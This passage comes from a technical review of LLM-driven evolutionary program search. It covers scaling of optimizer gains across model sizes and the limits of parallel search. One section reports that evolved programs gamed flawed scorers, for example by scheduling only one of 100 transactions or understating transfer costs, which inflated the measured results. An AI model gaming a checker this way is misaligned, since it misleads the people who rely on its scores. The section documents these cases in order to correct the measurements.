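For the same reason, a small lead in score can correspond to a large saving in compute. If each further doubling of the Heilbronn samples added 1.37%, independent sampling would need about 15 doublings, or more than 30,000 times as much compute, to make up a 23% deficit. On Cloudcast, one or two doublings would make up a 5% deficit. On circle packing, evolution was up to 4% ahead and the last doubling of samples added nothing measurable, so more sampling might never close the gap.

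Oved and colleagues had to stop the comparison when the independent samples ran out, after evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged compute. Evolution was still improving at that point, so they regard its measured leads as lower bounds.

The result depends on the model as well as the task. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and by 1% to 7% on circle packing, similar to the results with gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks. Its lead on one of these, Cloudcast, was 53% to 59%, whereas it had almost no advantage there with gpt-5-mini.

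None of the five tasks involves training a model, which affects how far the results carry over to learning algorithms. Suppose testing each attempt requires a training run that uses as much compute as 100 independent samples. If one sample is one unit of compute, an independent attempt takes 101 units and an evolved one takes 106, about 5% more. Comparing equal numbers of tests is then almost the same as comparing equal compute, and independent sampling no longer gets six times as many attempts.

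### Programs that cheat the scorer

Before the team checked the winning programs, evolution's biggest success was on transaction scheduling, where one system scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, explains that the scorer never checked whether a schedule included every transaction. The system's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each of three workloads and finished very quickly. When the team counted only complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02.

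Two of that system's 40 runs found the trick. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of finding it, and the chance that at least one of 40 runs finds it is about 87%. A larger search is therefore more likely to find a flaw in the scorer, and the inflated score can look like a very high return on the added compute.

Evolution also spreads a trick once it has found one. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all cheated in the same way. Comparing by tokens would not have exposed the cheating, because the search found the trick early and the ratio was 5.06 by either measure. The researchers had to rerun the programs and check what they did.

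Other scorers had similar flaws. One Cloudcast program understated its transfer costs, and removing it cut the evolutionary system's lead from 8% to 5%. On PRISM, programs that left most requests unanswered would have won 22 of 120 runs if the team had not filtered them out. The two geometry scorers checked the finished constructions, and none of the winning programs exploited a scoring flaw.

### How elaborate does the guidance need to be?

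The simplest guided search keeps editing the best program found so far. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had a language model write 64 or 512 edits to the current program per round, and replaced that program with the best edit whenever the edit scored at least as well. In the control, the model wrote the same number of edits, all to the original program.

Hill sampling was clearly better on circle packing, where it slightly improved on the best previously published result in under five hours on eight H100s. It also produced the best program on a problem about overlapping functions posed by Paul Erdős, although the control did well on average. On a problem about sets of integers, no method was significantly better than the others. The starting code for that problem considered only integers below 250, while the best known sets contain far larger ones.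 A separate run with a different model, no starting code and a hint about large numbers reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score, up from about 96%.

On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several good programs, favouring varied ones, running separate populations and showing the model the output of its code. None of these additions helped significantly. They ran each method only three times, so they could have missed small benefits.

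Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran a much larger comparison, with more than 3.1 million attempts by four models on three mathematics problems. They tested 30 ways of choosing which programs to edit. Their baseline, Sequential Best-of-N, always edits the best program so far, much like hill sampling. Because this baseline is itself a guided search, the study cannot show whether guidance beats independent sampling.

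No method was significantly better than this baseline across the 12 combinations of model and problem, after a correction for the number of methods tested. The most promising method picked a parent from the whole history 20% of the time. Its p-value was 0.023 before the correction and 0.678 after. Versions of OpenEvolve with all its components did worst.

Stopping weak runs early improved results in a simulation by Gupta and colleagues. The simulation started 12 runs with different methods and kept the best five after a quarter of the run, the best two after half and the best one after three quarters. This used as much compute as five full runs, and the average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five baseline runs.

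Changing how a problem is formulated can matter more than changing the search method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gave each method $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematics problems, though ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each. Reformulating one of these problems to allow a wider class of solutions let every method improve its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, whereas searching under the old formulation had improved it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

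They also found that hints in the prompt may explain part of ShinkaEvolve's quick success at packing circles. It reached its published result in all three runs with its standard prompt, which includes expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

### Comparisons on training tasks

Guidance helped more in a comparison that involved training models. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for tuning 14 settings of the small language model from Karpathy's autoresearch. Each method had 24 hours of training on one GPU and three separate runs. The original settings gave a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte (lower is better). Random search lowered the loss to 0.9873. TPE, a standard method that learns which settings tend to give good results, lowered it to 0.9768, a gain almost four times as large.

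More than half of random search's trials ran out of memory, compared with 11% of TPE's. But failed trials ended within 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 trials per run, compared with about 280 for TPE. Most of TPE's advantage must therefore have come from choosing better settings rather than completing more trials.

Two of the three methods that used Qwen3.5-27B to choose values for the same 14 settings did worse than random search. When Claude Opus 4.6 could edit the code freely, it reached 0.9770, about as good as TPE. The best result, 0.9739, came from having Opus propose about 30% of the trials and a classical method propose the rest. Ferreira and colleagues did not count the compute used by the language models.

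Comparisons of search methods also need to control for the starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) attributes a language model's apparent advantage in tuning models for tabular data to the good default settings it started from. A classical search that started from the same settings caught up within a few tests and then overtook the language model.

Results on machine-learning competitions were similar to those of the tuning experiment. Gideoni and colleagues allowed each method 24 hours per competition. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two of the ten competitions. A simple method that showed the model some earlier working programs matched or beat AIDE in six.

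### When guidance pays

Guided search seems to help when good candidates are rare but editing a fairly good candidate often produces a better one. This is true of AutoML-Zero's programs, the Heilbronn problem and Si and colleagues' training code. Guidance helps much less when random candidates are already nearly as good as the best, as in DARTS's search space, or when differences between candidates are too small for the test to measure reliably.

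A team can test whether guided search beats random sampling before committing its whole budget. It can draw a batch of independent candidates, then use equal amounts of compute to edit the best of them and to draw more. If the best edited candidate beats the best new one by more than the noise in the test, and still does the whole task, guided search is probably worth using. Otherwise, a better test or a wider search space is likely to help more than a more elaborate search.

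## Do gains found in small training runs hold in large ones?

The most reliable test of a learning algorithm is a training run as large as the one people want it for, but few searches can afford many of those. Training a language model takes about

C = 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Researchers often use about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the model that made it popular. The compute is then about 120 × N², so a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much. The table shows how many tests a budget of 10²² FLOPs allows.

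| Weights in the test model | FLOPs per test | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8,300 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.83 |

The compute for Primer's whole search would have covered only 18 tests of models with 1 billion weights. By the earlier formula for proxies, 8,300 small tests are a better use of the budget than 83 larger ones if the correlation between small-test and larger-test scores is above about 0.64.

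### Optimizers at several sizes

Much of the evidence on whether gains carry over comes from optimizers, because several teams have compared the same ones at different model sizes. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each optimizer on models of up to 520 million weights by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. This took too much compute at 1.2 billion, so they predicted the best settings there from curves fitted to the smaller models. They calculated each speed-up from how many more tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss.

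The fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, Muon no longer improved the average score on ten benchmarks (66.98%, compared with 67.15% for AdamW). A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

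In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no such decline. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. They tuned each optimizer only on the smallest model and then adjusted its settings by a rule as the models got wider. When they kept the settings constant, the advantage quickly disappeared.

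The disagreement probably comes from weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero and is also used in AdamW and Lion. Wen and colleagues adjusted only Muon's step size as the models grew, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to a model's width. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the first team, supports this explanation. It links the shrinking gains to constant weight decay, which it replaces with Hyperball, a method that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and each update. Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster, measured in tokens, than the versions with weight decay on models of up to 1.2 billion weights.

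Results from larger models also make a steady decline less likely. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights, trained on trillions of tokens. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested four models of a type mostly used to generate images and video, with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. At every size, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps. But its steps took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

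A lower pretraining loss may also stop being an advantage after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon's lead over AdamW after pretraining shrank as models grew, with tokens per weight held constant. Models trained with Muon also forgot more during fine-tuning. In larger models, AdamW needed less pretraining data per weight to come out ahead after fine-tuning.

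### What became of Lion and Primer

Lion's speed-up over AdamW on language models seemed to grow with model size in early tests, but later benchmarks showed the opposite. On a collection of books, Chen and colleagues found Lion 1.5 times as fast as AdamW for a model with 336 million weights and twice as fast for one with 731 million. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Lion was up to 5% slower than AdamW, and its disadvantage widened as models grew.

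Poor tuning of AdamW may explain part of the difference. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's speed on a 100-million-weight model by changing only the step size in a widely copied recipe. They also found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so comparing them at the same settings puts one at a disadvantage. However, Chen's team tuned each optimizer separately.

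In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found that Lion could beat AdamW in a model with 124 million weights if the batches were large enough or the step size rose slowly enough at the start of training. The ranking of optimizers hardly changed at 210 million weights. At 720 million, however, Lion fell behind AdamW even with large batches, a problem that tests at the smaller sizes could easily have missed.

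Lion still has practical advantages. It needs less memory, so Chen and colleagues could train one image model on 8 chips instead of 16. Its steps were also 2% to 15% faster, which could make up for needing up to 5% more tokens. Google uses it to train a model that predicts clicks on search ads.

Primer's largest claimed saving, a factor of 4.2, depends heavily on which model it is compared with. That figure is relative to the original T5, an older model with 537 million weights, but So and colleagues also trained a Transformer with three improvements that other researchers had already published.

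| Model | TPU-hours to reach a perplexity of 13.25 | TPU-hours to reach 12.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 15,700 | not reached |
| Improved Transformer | 4,600 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 3,800 | 8,300 |

At the original model's final perplexity, the known improvements had already cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.4, and Primer was 1.2 times as fast as the improved Transformer. At the lower perplexity, it was twice as fast. But a better architecture's advantage grows when both models train for a long time at a fixed size, and So and colleagues warn that researchers can exaggerate it by training the baseline for longer than makes sense. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, between 23 and 385 million weights, Primer was faster by a roughly constant factor.

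Squaring an activation function, the more effective of Primer's two main changes, has remained in use. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it was among the standard techniques in a contest to train a 124-million-weight model as fast as possible. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) retested it at 3 billion weights, where it raised an average benchmark score by only 0.009, the smallest gain among seven changes that had helped at 1.2 billion weights. Each change was run only once, so the order of the seven could be due to chance.

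### Improvements that small models undervalue

Some changes help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before them, using models with at most 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending their curves of loss against compute to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

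The factor grows because the two losses fall at different rates. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is a × C^(−k) for the old algorithm and a′ × C^(−k′) for the new one. The new algorithm then reaches the loss that the old one reaches with compute C by using C/f(C), where

f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − k/k′)

If the exponents k and k′ are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If k = 0.08 and k′ = 0.10, the saving grows as C^0.2, or tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute. With these exponents, a search that tested only small models would reject an algorithm that needs three times as much compute as its rival at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, even though it would catch up at about 2.4 × 10²⁰ and need less than a third as much at 10²³.

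Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change that depends on scale, the move to the Chinchilla ratio of training data to model size. An earlier rule put too much compute into larger models and too little into data. The two rules agree at the small scales where researchers derived the older one, so tests at those scales could not have shown which was better. At 2023 compute levels, the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7.

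Together, the two changes account for 88% of the progress the team reconstructed, on a logarithmic scale. This figure is extrapolated very far, from models with at most 29 million weights to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Better settings for LSTMs could also narrow the gap. The other changes the team tested, such as new activation functions and ways of normalising signals, seemed to cut compute by about the same factor at every scale, so small tests are well suited to finding improvements of that kind.

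A poorly tuned baseline can hide a benefit that grows with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that most of the apparent gain from a variant of Muon disappeared when ordinary Muon was given a better combination of step size and weight decay. At one model size, only 7% to 10% of the gain survived. The remaining gain grew with model size, but the largest model had only 94 million weights, and the paper warns against extrapolating beyond that.

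### Ways to check, and what they take

One remedy is to train each finalist at several sizes and fit a scaling curve. With models of 100, 200, 400 and 800 million weights, one curve takes about 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the compute of 85 tests at the smallest size. The largest model uses three quarters of that. Curves for ten finalists would use a tenth of the 10²² FLOP budget if no run needs tuning.

In practice, tuning adds a lot to the compute needed to compare optimizers. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights to compare 11 optimizers. This took about 30,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 2,700 per optimizer. Primer's search tested 25,000 candidates in slightly fewer chip-hours than that whole comparison, though on different chips.

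The curves also have to be very accurate. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in a language model's loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. At that rate, a 0.5% error in the loss changes the estimated speed-up by about 10%, which is as large as the advantage Wen's team first measured for Muon at 1.2 billion weights.

Another remedy is a rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones, which avoids tuning at every size. The best-known rule, μP, keeps the change in each layer's output about the same size at every width. Each unit adds up signals from every unit in the previous layer. If that layer becomes twice as wide and every weight still moves by the same amount, the sum changes about twice as much, so an optimizer like Adam should halve its step size. Muon already controls the overall size of its updates and can keep the same step size in the hidden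 layers. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (Ren, Liu and colleagues) extends such rules to the length of training, for Muon with weight matrices held at a fixed norm.

These rules take little compute to apply, but different optimizers need different ones. μP worked poorly for SOAP until Qiu and colleagues made SOAP process each matrix in fixed-size blocks. An automated search may produce optimizers that nobody has analysed, and a good one with the wrong rule will look as if it doesn't scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recommends exploring the settings of small models thoroughly before applying simple rules. It also points out that small models are unusually hard to tune, so a badly tuned baseline can mislead a search from the start.

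Staged selection, which also produced Lion, tests only the best small-scale candidates at larger sizes. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a search that used models with about 150 million weights and scaled only the best candidate to 1.3 billion. By the formula above, one of the larger runs took about 58 times as much compute as a full-length run at the smaller size.

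A small training run can separate good changes from bad ones without reliably ranking the good ones, which makes it risky to scale up only the winner. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, all seven changes that helped at 1.2 billion weights also helped at 3 billion, and two that clearly hurt at the smaller size still hurt at the larger one. But the correlation between the rankings of the seven at the two sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few changes.

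Promoting several candidates to larger tests is therefore safer. A budget of 10²² FLOPs covers 5,000 tests at 100 million weights, 100 at 300 million and 20 at 1 billion. Splitting the budget this way lowers the expected best small-scale score by only about 0.13 standard deviations compared with using it all for small tests. However, this approach still misses any algorithm that does badly at 100 million weights but would have done well at 10 billion.

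### The effect on a search's returns

If a speed-up shrinks with scale, it takes much more later training to save as much compute as the search used. By the break-even formula used for Primer, a search that uses S units of compute and finds a lasting speed-up of 1.4× breaks even once later training would have used 3.5 × S without the speed-up. If the speed-up falls to 1.1×, the break-even point rises to 11 × S.

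Training length matters as well as model size. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a search tested programs for training language models in runs of ten minutes. When the researchers ran one of these programs for an hour, it stayed ahead of the reference program for about 51 minutes and then lost its lead. The search's discoveries were still useful, because a new search that combined them and trained each candidate for an hour lowered the final loss from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte.

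Running more small tests cannot correct a ranking that changes with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studied how many times to repeat the training text when there is too little of it. In a model with 35 million weights, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. In a model with 80 million weights, 24 repetitions gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36, which is a large difference for a language model. Repeating the test on the smaller model would have measured the advantage of 36 repetitions more precisely, but it would not have shown that the advantage reverses in the larger model. To detect such reversals, a search has to use some of its compute on larger models, even though it can then test fewer candidates.

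## Can more machines replace more generations?

A search with more compute can test more candidates at once or run for more rounds. The choice doesn't affect random search, because the best of 1,000 independent candidates is equally good on average whether one machine tests them over 1,000 hours or 1,000 machines test them in one. It matters a lot when a search builds on earlier finds, because no machine can improve a candidate that the search has not found yet. Si and colleagues' search, for example, used ten batches of ideas, so it had only nine chances to build on earlier results.

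### Four improvements in a row

Take again an algorithm that needs four improvements in a fixed order, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per test, and let every test take an hour. In each round, M machines test M variants of the best algorithm so far. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M, so each improvement takes an average of

1 / (1 − (1 − p)^M)

rounds. Reia, Aquino and Fontanari (2019), in *The surprising little effectiveness of cooperative algorithms in parallel problem solving*, use this formula for M agents that guess at random, and it applies here to each of the four steps.

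| Machines | Average time | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 hours | 4,000 |
| 100 | 42 hours | 4,200 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 hours | 6,300 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 hours | 40,000 |

Going from one machine to 100 cuts the time by a factor of 95 and adds only 5% to the number of tests. With 10,000 machines, about ten find the same improvement in every round, but the search needs only one. Adding machines can't cut the time below four hours, because the test of each improvement can't start until the previous test has finished.

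The best number of machines depends on how many extra tests a team would run to save time. If finishing an hour sooner is worth 100 extra tests, the best number is about 420 machines, which would finish in about 12 hours and run about 4,900 tests.

The four-hour limit assumes that each candidate contains at most one new improvement. If a candidate had a one-in-a-million chance of containing two, a million machines would find such a candidate in about 63% of rounds. In this example, using a thousand times as many machines adds roughly one more improvement per round.

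### Progress grows with the logarithm

The same pattern holds much more generally. Lehre and Sudholt (2019) prove in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* that if the probability of a step forward falls exponentially with its size, the average progress of the best of λ candidates grows no faster than the logarithm of λ. If each further unit of progress is half as likely as the last, multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds about 3.3 units per round, whether from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

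Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, reach a similar limit by counting information. If a search tests λ variants in parallel and records only which one won, the round has about λ possible outcomes, which is log₂ λ bits of information. Singling out one of K equally likely answers takes log₂ K bits, so the search needs at least about

log K / log λ

rounds. With a billion possible answers, that means at least six rounds for 32 machines and three for 1,000. Real searches need far more rounds than this, but the limit shows why adding machines is a weak substitute for adding rounds.

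A speed-up is linear if the time falls in proportion to the number of machines, so that the total number of tests grows by no more than a constant factor. Lehre and Sudholt call the number of machines at which this stops the cut-off point. They study searches over strings of n yes-or-no choices and show that any search of a certain kind, making λ tests per round, needs a total number of tests of at least the order of

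λn / ln λ + n ln n

With few machines the second term dominates, so adding machines barely changes the total. The first term dominates once there are many machines, and the number of rounds then falls only like n / ln λ, so going from 1,000 machines to a million halves the number of rounds at best.

The cut-off depends on how common improvements are. In one standard test problem, the score is the number of correct choices before the first wrong one. Only fixing that wrong choice raises the score, so about one edit in n helps, where n is the number of choices. Parallel testing stays efficient up to about n machines. In another problem, the score is the total number of correct choices. Early on, about half of all single edits help, so extra machines mostly find improvements when another machine has already found one. The cut-off is then only about ln n × ln(ln n), apart from a constant factor.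 For n = 1,000, the cut-offs are about 1,000 machines for the first problem and 13 for the second. The four-improvement example is like the first problem, with a cut-off near 1/p, or 1,000 machines.

These proofs cover searches that make each new candidate by randomly changing a single earlier one, favouring no position or value, but not searches that combine two earlier candidates or use language models that have learned which edits tend to work. These methods can take larger steps per round, but they still have to wait for a result before building on it.

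### Methods that use every result

Picking only the winner among 1,000 candidates gives a search about 10 bits of information, while ranking them all could give it up to about 8,500. Teytaud and Gelly show that using the full ranking can speed up a search in at least some cases. Their limits don't apply to methods that use gradients or the scores themselves.

Evolution strategies, which Metz and colleagues used to meta-train VeLO, do use the scores, because they estimate a gradient by averaging over many pairs of workers. If the update rule has d numbers and the search uses n pairs, the expected progress of one step, as a share of what an exact gradient would allow, is

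n / (n + d + 1)

This holds for noise-free tests on a bowl-shaped loss that is equally steep in all directions, with the best step size. With d = 10,000, the share is 1% for 100 pairs, 9% for 1,000, 50% for 10,000 and 91% for 100,000. When n is much smaller than d, doubling the number of workers nearly doubles the progress per round, so workers can replace rounds far more effectively than in a search that keeps only the winner. DiscoRL's parallel agents also contribute to a shared gradient.

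More workers still add almost nothing once the gradient estimate is close to exact. On a realistic loss, even an exact gradient gives only the direction of the next small step.

### How large should a population be?

In the four-improvement example, one machine uses the fewest tests, so the only reason to test more candidates per round is to save time. Many evolutionary searches, however, need a minimum population to work at all. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1998) studies a problem very similar to the example. A string has 40 bits in four blocks of ten, and its score rises only when the next block from the left is all ones. A random block has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all ones. In each generation, the search picks parents at random, favouring those with high scores, then copies them and flips each bit in the copies with a small probability.

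With 150 strings per generation and a 1.4% chance of flipping each bit, the search took an average of 190,000 tests, almost 50 times as many as in the example. At that flip rate, 87% of new strings leave the next block unchanged. Once three blocks are complete, about a third of new strings damage one of them.

At a slightly lower mutation rate, the search took the fewest tests with a population of about 140 strings. The number of tests rose only slowly as the population grew to 380. Below about 30 strings, the search could barely finish because it kept losing its best strings by chance before it could build on them. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield conclude that a population that is too small does much more harm than one that is too large.

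That asymmetry comes partly from their method, which does not automatically keep its best string. A search that always keeps its best candidate can't lose it by chance, but a small population may still get stuck, as in Real, Moore and colleagues' image search. More candidates per round don't always prevent this. Lehre and Sudholt mention problems that Jansen and colleagues constructed, in which producing more offspring greatly increases the number of generations.

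The best population size is hard to measure because results vary so much from run to run. In the setting that averaged 190,000 tests, the standard deviation was 100,000, about the same as for the sum of four random waiting times of equal average length.

### Waiting for the slowest test

If a search waits for all its machines to finish before starting the next round, each round takes as long as its slowest test. Suppose tests take between 30 and 90 minutes, with every length in between equally likely. With 100 machines, the slowest test in a round takes about 89 minutes, so the average machine is idle for a third of the time and the four improvements take about 63 hours.

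An asynchronous search avoids this by giving each machine a new candidate, built from the best one found so far, as soon as the machine finishes a test. The four improvements then take about 44 hours. If every test took exactly an hour, the asynchronous search would be slightly slower than one with rounds, at 44 hours compared with 42, because after each improvement most of its machines would still be testing variants of the old best candidate. An asynchronous search may also favour candidates with short tests, because these can become parents before candidates with longer tests have a score.

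### Populations that exchange candidates

Many machines can also run populations, or islands, that evolve independently and occasionally exchange good candidates. How often they should exchange candidates depends on whether slow progress or getting stuck is the greater risk.

In the four-improvement example, sharing every improvement immediately is best. If 100 machines never exchanged anything, one of them would have to find all four improvements by itself, and the fastest would take about 740 hours on average, compared with 42 hours with immediate sharing.

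Good candidates spread more slowly when populations exchange only with their neighbours than when they share with everyone. One measure of this is the takeover time, which Lässig and Sudholt describe as the time a single best candidate takes to spread through all populations by selection and exchange alone. If 100 populations form a ring and each passes its best candidate to both neighbours every round, a new best candidate takes 50 rounds to reach the farthest population. If they exchange only every tenth round, it takes about 500.

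Exchanging candidates slowly between machines helps when a promising candidate leads to a dead end. If half of all runs got stuck, seven separate runs would all get stuck less than 1% of the time. But a population that quickly copied one candidate everywhere could get stuck as a whole, as may have happened in AutoML-Zero's larger runs.

Reia and colleagues measured the effect of copying too much among agents searching for the best string of 12 bits. In one method, every updated agent copied one bit from the current leader and then mutated. When the scores had a single peak, this method at its best settings needed about a twentieth as many tests as random guessing, while two standard evolutionary methods needed about half as many. When the scores had several peaks, large populations that copied the leader did much worse than random guessing, because they filled up with copies of a string that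 was good but not the best. Reia and colleagues compare this to groupthink and suggest limiting how many agents can see the leader.

On the most rugged problems tested, random guessing equalled or beat all three methods. But those problems used 12-bit strings, and there are only 4,096 of those, few enough for guessing to work. With longer strings and a single peak, the evolutionary methods were far better than guessing.

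### AlphaEvolve with 2 to 20 threads

Georgiev and colleagues tested parallel search with a language model by running AlphaEvolve with 2, 5, 10 and 20 threads. They used it to try to improve a bound in an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The threads worked partly independently, but each could build on the others' best constructions.

Runs with 20 threads beat the best published bound much sooner than runs with 2, but they needed more language model calls in total. The team recommends many threads for fast results and fewer threads over a longer time to keep costs low. The results were noisy, even though they are averages over 100 runs with 2 threads and 10 runs with 20.

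In the four-improvement example, going from 2 machines to 20 adds only about 1% to the number of tests. A noticeable increase in calls therefore suggests that useful ideas were much more common on this problem, or that threads often repeated each other's work. Either way, AlphaEvolve seems to have been past the range where extra machines add almost nothing to the number of tests.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the exchange between threads helped. A fair test would compare one 20-thread run with the best of ten separate 2-thread runs, which use the same total number of threads. Average curves for each setting can't show which would do better.

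### Starting in parallel

Building on earlier results has a drawback for language models, because the prompt biases them towards what they have already tried. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, compared parallel and sequential search with equal numbers of tokens. In parallel search, the model repeatedly edits the same starting solution using a fixed prompt, while in sequential search the prompt includes recent solutions.

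The team built 12 simple sequential methods by combining four ways of asking for changes with three ways of choosing parents. They tried the methods on five tasks: transferring data between clouds, scheduling jobs, packing 26 circles, finding a short route through 100 cities, and writing a prompt for mathematics problems.

On every task, several sequential methods beat parallel search, but which ones won depended on the task and the model. Parallel search usually lost on the route problem but won on circle packing. A team that has to choose its method in advance can't count on picking one that beats parallel search.

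New solutions also became more and more alike in sequential searches, while parallel search produced a more varied set. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured diversity by representing each solution's content as a list of numbers and subtracting the average similarity between these lists from 1.

Forcing more variety with filters that reject exact or close copies did not reliably help. On circle packing, the 12 methods averaged a score of 2.44 without a filter and between 2.04 and 2.34 with the five filters tested, although the margins of error were wide. The best runs on the data-transfer task lost diversity over time. Narrowing the search seems to hurt when it has settled on a poor approach but help when it has found a good one.

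The quality of the first 15 solutions, however, helped predict a run's final score. The team therefore spent part of the token budget on parallel search, picked 15 of the best results, excluding near-copies, and started the sequential methods from those. On average, this beat both purely parallel and purely sequential search.

They then started three established systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, from the single best solution from the parallel stage. With the same total budget, the final scores were 2% to 21% higher than when the systems started from the original solution.

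It makes sense for a search to start editing its best candidates once additional independent draws bring little improvement. Sakarvadia and colleagues switch when the parallel score stops improving, using a rule with different settings for each task. They tested the rule on the same tasks, so the gains on a new task may be smaller.

A parallel start can also save time, since with enough machines the whole stage takes only one round. The team recommends running the tests in batches, however, because a search that runs them all at once can't use early results to decide when to stop.

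### Several runs or one long run?

With a fixed number of proposals, a team can make one long run or several shorter ones with different random seeds. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved et al.) compares these splits for three evolutionary systems. It uses the logs of 40 runs of 200 iterations for each system and task to calculate the expected best score for every combination of fewer runs and fewer iterations. The table shows the best split of about 800 proposals on two of the tasks, PRISM and Cloudcast.

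| Task | System | Runs | Iterations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | EvoX | 4 | 196 |
| PRISM | OpenEvolve | 36 | 22 |
| PRISM | AdaEvolve | 7 | 115 |
| Cloudcast | EvoX | 6 | 134 |
| Cloudcast | OpenEvolve | 5 | 162 |
| Cloudcast | AdaEvolve | 7 | 114 |

If an iteration took an hour and every run had its own machine, OpenEvolve's split on PRISM would take 22 hours and EvoX's would take 196. But neither more runs nor a better split could raise the score much on this task, since a single full-length EvoX run averaged 26.254 and the best of 40 scored 26.256. On Cloudcast, where the scores varied more, all three systems did best with a few long runs.

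The number of runs can also change which system looks best. On Cloudcast, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX ranked last by the average single run but first by the best of 40. That reversal is doubtful because, according to their later study of token use, EvoX's best program was the one that understated its transfer costs. The Heilbronn problem gives cleaner evidence because its scorer had no such flaw. AdaEvolve led by about 3% on the average single run, and EvoX led by 0.7% on the best of 40. For each system on this problem, the best of 40 runs scored 15% to 19% above the average single run but took 40 times as many proposals.

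Counting proposals also understates how many tokens long runs use, because prompts grow as a run continues. With equal numbers of tokens, the best splits might therefore shift towards more and shorter runs. Token use also differs between systems, averaging about 23,000 tokens per proposal for OpenEvolve, 27,000 for EvoX and 34,000 for AdaEvolve. Oved and colleagues could find the best splits only from complete logs, and how to predict one before a search starts is still an open question.

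## How fast can the loop turn when each test is a training run?

A search that builds on its own results needs a minimum number of rounds, however many machines it has, and each round lasts at least as long as one test. For learning algorithms, that test is usually a training run. This limit matters most when AI systems search for better ways to train AI systems, because each generation may propose ideas faster than the last but still has to wait for the training runs.

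### When most of the cycle is training

Suppose a cycle takes ten hours: one to propose a candidate and write its code, eight to train it and one to analyse the result. An AI system that does the first and last steps ten times as fast shortens the cycle to 8.2 hours, so the loop turns 1.22 times as fast. Even if those steps took no time, the loop would turn at only 1.25 times its original speed.

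Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the general result. If a share f of the time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes.

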